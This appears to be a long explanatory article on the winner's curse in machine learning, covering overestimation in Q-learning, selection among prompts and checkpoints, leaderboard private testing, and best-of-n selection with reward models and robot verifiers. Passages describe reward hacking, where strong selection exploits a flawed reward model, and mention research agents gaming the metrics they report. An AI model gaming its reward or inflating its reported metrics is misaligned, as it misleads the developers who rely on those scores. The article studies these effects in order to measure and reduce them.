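A geneticist picks the strongest results once per study, but some AI training algorithms pick the highest of several noisy estimates millions of times in one run and build each new estimate on the last pick. Developers then choose among the trained versions by their test scores, and may publish only the best one on a public leaderboard.

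### Learning from the highest estimate

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Q-learning, a classic algorithm of this kind, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step the program observes the immediate reward r and the next state s′, and moves its estimate toward

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′).

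The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose the next state offers ten actions, all worth zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 1.54 too high on average, so with γ = 0.95 the target is 1.46 too high. If every state offers ten such actions with fresh errors of the same size, each step back adds to the overestimate carried over from later states. The overestimate grows to 2.9 one step further back and 4.2 after another step, and it levels off at about 29.

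Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to analyze this effect. For n equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, they found that the target is too high by an average of

γε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

Apart from γ, this is the formula for the highest of n bidders' estimates in an auction. They expected the bias to be close to this maximum in robot navigation, where many movements lead to equally good places, and close to zero in games with few good moves.

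They also explained how the bias can make learning fail. Suppose the only reward comes from reaching a goal. Each step away from the goal should multiply the value by the discount factor γ, which is below 1, so the program can find the goal by moving toward higher values. If the overestimate added at each step cancels the discount, the program can no longer find the goal this way. In the worst case, this happens when γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), where c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), n is the number of actions and ε is the largest error as a fraction of the reward. With five actions and errors of up to 3%, that limit is 0.98. In their experiment, a simulated robot with five actions learned to reach its goal at lower discount factors but failed completely at 0.98. With another way of storing the estimates, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no reward was larger than 1.

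### Separating the choice from the valuation

In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of estimates, A and B, and learning them from separate experiences. Each update has four steps:

1. Pick one of the two sets at random to update, say A.
2. Find the action that A rates highest in the next state.
3. Look up B's estimate for that action.
4. Use B's estimate in the target for A.

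This double estimator applies sample splitting at every update. It has the opposite bias, because A sometimes picks an inferior action and B's estimate of that action is correct on average. The mean estimate is below the best action's value by the average regret. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 1, and every estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1. The highest single estimate averages 1.20, while the double estimator averages 0.76. If all the actions are equally good, the double estimator has no bias.

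Van Hasselt tested both methods on roulette, with 170 possible $1 bets and the option of walking away. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22, so a program that followed its estimates would never stop gambling. Changing how fast the learning steps shrink lowered the estimates to about $9.60. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

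Deep Q-networks (DQN) replace the table of estimates with a neural network, which introduces errors even when the rewards contain no randomness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compared DQN's estimates on 49 Atari video games with the rewards it actually earned, and found the estimates too high in every game. The overestimates were uneven across actions, whereas an equal overestimate for every action would do no harm. In two games, the scores fell as the estimates rose sharply.

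Double DQN corrects for this overestimation by picking an action with the current network and estimating that action's value with an older copy. It raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. But it did not help in every game. In Centipede the score fell from 63% to 21%, and in Pong the original DQN already played optimally despite overestimating.

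Double DQN evaluates the current network's choices with an older copy of that network, which shares many of its errors. In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead trained two sets of estimates that learn from each other, as in the original Double Q-learning. This reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and gave better overall results on 57 games.

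Two widely used algorithms for continuous actions such as steering, TD3 and SAC, train two value estimators and use the lower estimate. For a fixed action, if the two errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the lower estimate is 0.56 too low on average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends this choice because underestimates may slow learning, while overestimates can drive the program toward actions that only look good. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) warns that underestimation can also become a problem and tries to balance it against overestimation. Another approach discards the highest part of the estimated range of outcomes. In *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026), performance became much worse without that step.

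### Checkpoints, prompts and settings

Developers usually save many versions of a model during training (checkpoints), try different settings and prompts, and keep whatever scores best on a validation set. The winner's validation score is too high for the same reason the top score was in the earlier example of 100 versions on one test set.

The best score overstates accuracy more when the test has fewer questions. If a prompt's true accuracy is 70%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 11.5 percentage points on 16 questions and 2.9 points on 256. If four such prompts had independent errors, the best score would be about 12 points too high on average with 16 questions and 3 points too high with 256.

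In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the highest-scoring one if it beat the current version. Every round used the same questions. The researchers then scored the final version on 600 questions that had not been used for selection. In a preregistered study, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

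After the first round, most rewrites made the instructions worse, and only 4% to 39% improved them, depending on the model and task. Keeping only the rewrites that appear to be improvements exaggerates their gains, much as a significance threshold does. A rewrite that is truly worse than the current version by one standard error still has a 16% chance of scoring higher. When it does, its measured gain is too high by 1.5 standard errors on average.

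Reusing the questions may partly offset this inflation in later rounds. Once a lucky version becomes the current one, the next has to beat its inflated score. With 16 questions, the gains accepted against such a version were 5.2 points too high on average, whereas the model for fresh questions predicted 9.7. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism "lock-in" but did not test it directly.

They also examined GEPA and MIPROv2, two programs that search for better prompts. The table shows average gains in percentage points when the selection set had only 16 questions. TREC involves classifying questions, Banking77 involves classifying bank customers' requests, and GSM8K consists of school math problems.

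| System | Task | Gain on the selection questions | Gain on the 600 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model improving already good instructions | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Model improving already good instructions | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GEPA | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | about 5 | −1.6 |

These figures show how misleading GEPA's internal scores can be when the selection set is this small. With 256 questions and the same computing budget, GEPA's two gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures do not discredit them.

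More accurate scores did not always lead to better choices. Scoring on 256 questions instead of 16 raised the true gain of one small model on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but made no clear difference on GSM8K. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including a significance test and a Bayesian threshold, did no better over whole runs than accepting every apparent improvement.

The inflation can also be tiny. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) studied AutoML, software that automatically tries many machine-learning models, on 58 classification datasets. Reporting the best test score, instead of the test score of the model chosen on validation data, added only 0.11 accuracy points with 2 candidates and 0.27 with up to 80, though few searches reached 80. These figures are not directly comparable with Hu and Tang's, because the baseline here is already a well-chosen model.

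### AI systems that do research

AI research agents write code, train models and use a validation score to decide what to try next, so they may consult the same validation data hundreds of times. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score would raise the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

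Part of that figure is regret, because the validation score sometimes picks a worse submission. Another part is luck in the test scores, because choosing by test score also selects for luck. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much the agents overestimate their results. *AIRA_2* identifies two other causes of misleading validation scores: agents that game the metrics they report, and bugs that inflate the metrics. Neither is random noise, so a larger validation set would not remove them.

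Some common measures of the gap also mix the effect of selection with ordinary noise. *FML-bench* (2026) defines a signed gap, which is the validation improvement minus the test improvement, and an absolute gap, which ignores the sign. It tabulates the absolute gap, which would be positive on average even if nobody selected anything, because random differences in either direction add to it. The average signed gap measures inflation better, though it can also reflect a difference in difficulty between the validation and test questions.

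### How to report the chosen version

Hu and Tang recommend publishing a held-out score and its standard error next to the score used for selection. The held-out questions must not have been used in the search, and the original version should answer them too, since the claim is usually about an improvement. Readers also need to know how many versions the developers tried, including the discarded ones, and whether anyone resumed the search after seeing the held-out score.

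For their 16-question runs, Hu and Tang scored the original and final instructions on 64 fresh questions, which took only a tenth as many evaluations as the search. Using the fresh scores removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many real gains, and they estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

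A fair comparison between two methods also needs scores chosen in the same way. If developers report the best of 20 training runs for a new method and a single run for the old one, the new method tends to look better even when the two are equally good. Comparing the averages over all runs avoids this.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena rates models using visitors' comparisons of anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the best one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 over three months.

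Suppose a provider tests 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 such errors is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above zero, so the top rating will be about 20 points too high, even if the provider does nothing else to inflate it.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

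*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator, LMArena, objects that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap. They do, and a 17-point gap is unsurprising when each rating is uncertain by about 20 points either way. But the objection does not answer the criticism, because a provider who publishes only the higher rating benefits from this noise.

LMArena's objection to the simulations is stronger. Singh and colleagues report two inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. If scores are normally distributed, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. LMArena says the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. The simulated versions also differ in true quality, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model, which a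 leaderboard should help people do.

LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a model faces equally strong opponents whose ratings are known, N votes give its rating a standard error of about 347/√N points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good versions would then be rated about 14 points too high. The 10-point error in the example above corresponds to about 1,200 votes.

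The operator also says that the bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive. But as with any retest, it disappears at once only if the rating leaves out the old votes. If a provider picks a version after 3,000 votes and the site adds 2,000 new ones to the same average, 60% of the overestimate remains. For providers that test more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every version's score and limit the number of private tests.

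LMArena and Singh and colleagues also disagree about access to private testing. LMArena says any provider may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, under a policy it published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect that only some providers knew they could run them. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on it.

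### Selection, contamination and training for the test

A high score can also come from contamination (test questions leaking into the training data) or from deliberate training on similar questions, and these have different effects.

| Cause | Score of a version nobody selected | Winner's score on new questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by noisy scores | Right on average | Falls |
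| Contamination | Too high | Falls |
| Training on similar questions | Right for that kind of question | Holds up, though other tasks may not improve |

Evaluators therefore need more than new questions to separate the effects of selection and contamination. They can score the unselected versions on both the old and the new questions, because leaked questions inflate the scores of all versions trained on them.

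In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues studied the effect of training on similar questions. They trained models on different mixtures of data and compared the models' answers with those of a reference model on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles the site. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and is judged by a language model instead of people, so the result may not carry over to the site's ratings.

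## Picking the best of many AI answers with a reward model

Developers use noisy scores to choose among a model's answers as well as among models. A language model picks each word partly at random, so its answers to the same question differ. In best-of-n sampling, a developer generates n answers, scores them all and shows the user only the highest-scoring one.

The scores usually come from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict which answers people like. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The reward model scores each answer, and training adjusts the model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher score. The usual training formula gives the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is A's score minus B's. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points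 means 95%.

Here each answer is an option, its true value V is how good people would find it on careful reading, and the reward model's score is the proxy score U. Unlike a consultant's estimate or a clinical measurement, a reward model's score for a given answer is the same every time, so the errors are random only because the answers are. Scoring the winner again with the same model therefore can't show that it was overrated.

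As n grows, the winner's average score never falls, but its average true value can do one of two things:

- It can keep rising, only more slowly than the score. The score then overstates the answer, but drawing more answers still helps.
- It can rise and then fall. Past the peak, drawing more answers makes the chosen one worse. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

The winner's score goes up in both cases, so a developer can tell them apart only by measuring true quality at several values of n.

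### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurement of this kind. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote n answers to each question, a proxy model picked the answer it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

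A single batch of N answers to a question is enough to estimate the result of best-of-n for every n up to N. If the answers are sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the answer in position i has the highest proxy score in a random subset of n answers with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is the average of the gold scores, weighted by these probabilities.

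To measure how hard the selection was, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the chosen answers and the language model's ordinary answers. It is the average, over the chosen answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made them. For best-of-n it depends only on n. Let u be the share of ordinary answers that score below a given answer. For that answer to win, the other n − 1 must all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u over winners is −1/n, which gives

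KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat. Gao and colleagues plotted their results against d, the square root of the KL divergence.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Expected maximum m(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 3.85 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 4.26 |

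The last column is the expected maximum of n normal draws, as in the earlier sections, and stays close to 1.3 times d. With normal true values and independent normal errors, the winner's score and its true value would therefore both rise almost linearly with d, but the true value would rise more slowly.

The gold scores did not follow a straight line. For best-of-n they fitted

gold score = d(α − βd),

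where a score of zero is the average for a single unselected answer. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) By this formula, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the best n is 10, choosing the best of about 740 answers is no better than taking the first one. If the best n is 100, the gain lasts until about 5 million.

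Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its fit above n = 1,000 was a prediction. The two coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, and β fell as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger, 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

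They also used the proxies for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself instead of filtering its answers. Gold scores again rose and then fell, along a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original for the same gain, but the gold score peaked somewhat higher.

Results vary a lot around the averages. Gao and colleagues list the answers that a small proxy picked for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

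| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer was among the first ten, but the proxy scored another answer higher once there were more to choose from. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so its scores are a poor guide to riddle answers. The experiment measures how far the proxies departed from the gold model, but not any further gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that reward models tend to resemble each other, so results with a gold model may not carry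 over to human judges.

### What noise can and cannot explain

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to two different problems. The proxy score also rose roughly linearly with d, but with a slope steeper than α. They interpret the difference between the two slopes as regressional Goodhart, the part of the selection that favours errors in the proxy score. This is the ordinary disappointment described in the earlier sections. The split is approximate, because they could not find a formula that fitted the proxy scores well.

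"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning failures outside the range of the training data. In the paper's example, longer answers are always better among the training pairs, so the reward model learns to reward length. Strong selection then favors answers much longer than any in training, where extra length no longer helps. β falls as the proxy reward model gets larger, which fits this account because a larger model may generalize better to unusual answers, but the experiment did not test the cause directly.

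Independent normal noise cannot make the average true value of the chosen answer fall as n grows. With normal true values, the regression formula makes the average true value rise with the score, so a larger n must raise both. If the true value falls, at least one assumption is wrong. The errors may have a different distribution, or they may depend on the kind of answer the reward model is scoring.

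*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. It shows that if the scores of incorrect answers vary more, the chosen answers can get worse as n grows, even when both groups' scores are normally distributed.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers score 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A correct answer then outscores a wrong one 80% of the time.

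| n | Median winning score | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 27% |

Wrong answers usually score lower than correct ones, but their scores vary more, so they outnumber correct answers above a score of about 4.9. As n grows, the winning score eventually passes that point. In the earlier example of 20 options in two groups, the noisier group likewise supplied most of the winners.

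The right remedy depends on why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times on fresh comparisons during reinforcement learning would add βd log k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed the same each time. The gain would come from repairing errors on unusual answers. Retraining would not reduce the part of the loss that α captures.

### What a reward model's accuracy predicts

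Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) works out what accuracy implies about best-of-n if the reward model's only flaw is independent, normally distributed noise.

Take two random answers. Let D be the difference between their true values and E the difference between their errors, so that the scores differ by D + E. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when D and D + E have the same sign. If the reliability of the scores is r, D has a share r of the variance of D + E, so the correlation between the two is √r. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation √r have the same sign with probability

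accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π.

(Wen and colleagues leave this as an integral and solve it numerically, but the integral reduces to this formula.) Solving for r gives

r = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2)).

An accuracy of 50%, which is chance, gives a reliability of 0, and 75% gives exactly 0.5. We can then use the earlier formulas to predict the outcome of best-of-n. The figures below are for n = 100, in standard deviations of true value.

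| Accuracy | Reliability | Winner's true value | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.77 | 1.73 | 7.34 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.79 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 1.77 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 2.03 | 0.48 | 1.07 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 2.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

On these assumptions, even a reward model with 60% accuracy finds answers well above average, although its scores grossly exaggerate how good they are.

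Wen and colleagues then checked how well accuracy predicts real outcomes. They trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and used each model as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of the possible improvement achieved was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy is therefore informative, but proxies with similar accuracy could behave very differently. As n rose to 1,280, the true scores hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another.

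An accuracy test can miss the problem because it uses typical answers, while best-of-n selects extreme ones. A reward model might rank answers perfectly, except that it gives the top score to the one answer in 1,000 that is worthless. It would misrank only the pairs that include such an answer, so its accuracy would be 99.8%. If its errors were independent noise, that accuracy would imply almost no loss in answer quality.

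| n | Chance of picking a worthless answer | Chance that the pick beats an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

At n = 1,000, the developer would do better to pick at random. A test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two examples of the flaw, too few to notice among the ordinary disagreements of human judges. Wen and colleagues found that testing with five answers per question instead of two improves the prediction somewhat, but the developer still learns little from five answers about the best of 1,000.

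### How bad it can get in theory

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove limits that hold for any pattern of errors. They measure the reward model's error by ε, the root-mean-square gap between its scores and the true values over the language model's ordinary answers. They measure the language model's coverage by C, which is large when good answers are rare. If the aim is a correct answer and 5% of the language model's answers are correct, C is 20.

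They compare the chosen answer with a fixed standard, such as always answering correctly. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough n, the shortfall is at most a constant times

C × log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term is the risk that none of the n answers is good, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the risk of picking an answer that the reward model overrates. It follows from the factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ above, which is at most n. Selection therefore makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, so it can multiply the average squared error by at most n and the typical error by at most √n.

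In the earlier sections, regret meant the gap between the chosen option and the best one on the list, which can widen even as the chosen option improves. Huang and colleagues measure the shortfall against a fixed standard, so when it grows, the answers are getting worse. They prove that for some combinations of language model and reward model, the shortfall grows like ε√n. But this is a worst case, and with independent normal noise the answers keep improving as n grows.

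Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n's guaranteed shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate would improve best-of-n's guarantee by a factor of about 100. Huang and colleagues designed a more cautious selection rule that reaches the better rate.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) partly defend the simple method. They argue that average reward is often the wrong measure, because people only compare answers and nobody observes a true numerical reward. They instead use the win rate, the chance that people would prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary one. They also replace ε with the share of answer pairs that the reward model misranks.

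Judged by win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that draws and scores answers, up to a logarithmic factor. The result differs for average reward mainly because win rate limits the damage from a single bad answer. A terrible answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly inferior one, but it can lower an average reward much more. This defense of best-of-n therefore depends on the use, since win rate is a sensible measure for a chatbot's style but a poor one if a rare answer could do serious harm.

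The defense also holds only when n is well chosen. The first term in Sriraman and Block's bound is n times the share of misranked pairs, times a logarithm, so the risk still grows with n. For example, the flaw in the reward model with 99.8% accuracy comes to dominate which answer is picked as n approaches 1,000. For right-or-wrong questions, the two measures coincide, and both papers find that best-of-n is close to optimal at the right n.

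### Tests on questions with known answers

For math problems, checking the answer can replace the gold model. Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, answer grade-school math questions from GSM8K and compared a single answer with the best of 8,192.

| Reward model | Parameters | Change in accuracy from best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% |
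| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% |

With the weakest reward model, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, ending below that of a single answer. The other three still gave a gain at a very large n, though the gain may have been larger at a smaller n. On a harder set of math problems, all four reward models gave gains, from 3% for OASST, which was within its margin of error, to 42% for Llama-RM. The models differ in training data and design as well as size, so we can't conclude from the table that size alone made the difference.

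Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found steeper falls in accuracy with a different language model and the same weak reward model, OASST. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether unusual answers cause the fall. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary answers, and used its prediction error to measure how unusual an answer was. Subtracting this error from the score reduced the fall on GSM8K from 7.7 points to 1.5 and raised the peak to 82.6%. This supports the view that the reward model fails mostly on answers unlike those it usually sees. On the reasoning tasks, though, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer got 22.1% correct at n = 512, while the combined score got only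 11.0%. OASST evidently judged answers to those tasks poorly, and the penalty for unusual answers did not fully correct this.

Training the reward model on more comparisons raises the peak gold score, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of human-style comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score for any n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds about four fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 instead of 0.992), so the exact formula is uncertain, but both fits rule out growth in proportion to the data. Each recorded peak is also slightly too high, because picking the highest of several measured averages favors those with upward errors.

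### Robots that choose among movements

The same method can choose physical actions. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. Every few steps, the model proposed N short movements, and a verifier predicted the result of each and picked the best. The verifier's score gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The verifier works like a reward model, but its predictions come from a physics simulator instead of human preferences.

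The study was done entirely in simulation, so the researchers could control the verifier's errors exactly. In one version, they added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran each of 60 tasks ten times for every kind of error and several values of N.

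| Verifier | Safe completion, N = 1 | Safe completion, N = 75 | Safety violations, N = 1 | Safety violations, N = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed (average of three) | 43.8% | 47.0% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Perfect | 43.8% | 49.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% |

Over all the tasks, searching more widely with a flawed verifier still helped. It raised safe completion by about half as much as a perfect verifier would have, but reduced violations by only a fifth as much.

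In some tasks the robot did worse as N grew. When the simulated arm was too responsive, safe completion in the hardest tasks near human hands fell from 82% to 70% as N went from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the robot handed over a soda can and the predicted positions had errors, completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. When it placed a banana with an arm that responded too weakly, violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50.

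These cases are weaker evidence than they look. Khattar and colleagues say they chose them for their strong effect, so the winner's curse may have inflated the size of the falls. The soda result comes from ten attempts at each N. Successes fell from five to one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 14% of the time. The fall from 82% to 70% is about 1.4 standard errors.

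Their analysis of single decisions is more convincing. For the version with errors in object positions, they saved all 75 candidate movements at each decision and applied the selection rule to only the first N, so they could compare different values of N on the same situations. The rule first discarded every movement that the verifier predicted to be unsafe and then took the one with the best task score. It chose a movement that was actually unsafe in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. A stricter safety filter using the same predictions would not have caught any of these movements, because the verifier had predicted no violation.

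## How many candidates to search

Each new candidate may be better than the current leader, or it may only have a luckier score. If true values and errors are normal and independent, the winner's average true value keeps rising with the number of candidates, and the only reason to stop is cost. In the earlier example, the projects' true values and errors both have a standard deviation of $10 million. If each evaluation costs $50,000, the best number of projects to search is a little over 50. Searching 20 projects instead of 10 raises the average true value of the chosen one by $2.3 million and costs an extra $0.5 million, while searching 200 instead of 100 raises it by $1.7 million and costs an extra $5 million.

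The experiments with reward models, and perhaps some of the robot tasks, showed that the chosen option can also get worse as n grows. More searching is then harmful even if it uses no extra resources.

### Which scores matter at each n

Let u be an option's score quantile, the share of ordinary options that score below it, and let Q(u) be the average true value of options at that quantile. The average true value of the best of n is then

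V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du,

with u running from 0 to 1. The weight n × uⁿ⁻¹ is the factor from the previous section by which selection multiplies an option's probability. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, take this identity from earlier work and use it to find out when a search goes wrong. At n = 64, about half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. At n = 1,000, half of it lies above the 99.93rd.

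Only the ranking of the scores matters here, so a badly miscalibrated score can still be safe to search with. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which every option's score is too high by the same amount.

The identity also gives the value of one more candidate. A newcomer changes the choice only if it beats the current leader. The leader is below quantile u with probability uⁿ, and the newcomer is above it with probability 1 − u, so

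V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ Q′(u) × uⁿ × (1 − u) du,

where Q′(u) is the slope of Q. The product uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1). When there are already 99 candidates, the value of another one therefore depends mostly on whether true values rise or fall around the 99th percentile of scores. More searching can make the choice worse only if, somewhere in the ranking, options with higher scores are worth less on average than options with slightly lower ones.

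### How the largest errors decide the outcome

Gui and colleagues work out what happens at very large n if the true values have an upper and a lower limit and the errors are independent of them:

- With normal errors, the choice keeps improving and approaches the best possible value.
- With Laplace errors, whose frequency falls by a constant factor for each extra unit of size, the choice levels off above the average but below the best.
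- With heavy-tailed errors, the choice eventually returns to the value of an average option. If some smaller n does better than a random pick, there is therefore a best n, beyond which more candidates do harm.

Suppose half of the options are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The errors in every column of the table have a standard deviation of 1, and the heavy-tailed ones follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails).

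| Score | Chance the option is good: normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 4 | 97% | 80% | 74% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 80% | 63% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 80% | 56% |

A good option needs an error of 7 to score 8, and a worthless one needs an error of 8. Under the normal distribution, errors of about 7 are 1,800 times as common as errors of about 8, so a score of 8 is strong evidence that the option is good. Under the Laplace distribution, they are about 4 times as common, and the ratio stays the same for larger errors. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, they are only 1.7 times as common, and the ratio approaches 1 as the errors get larger, so extreme scores provide almost no evidence about which options are good.

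With the heavy-tailed errors, about one option in 200 scores above 4 and one in 2,000 above 8, so a search can reach the unhelpful part of the table without being enormous. For somewhat larger errors of the same shape, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 11. The best n is 5 with 1 degree of freedom and between 22 and 24 with 5 degrees of freedom.

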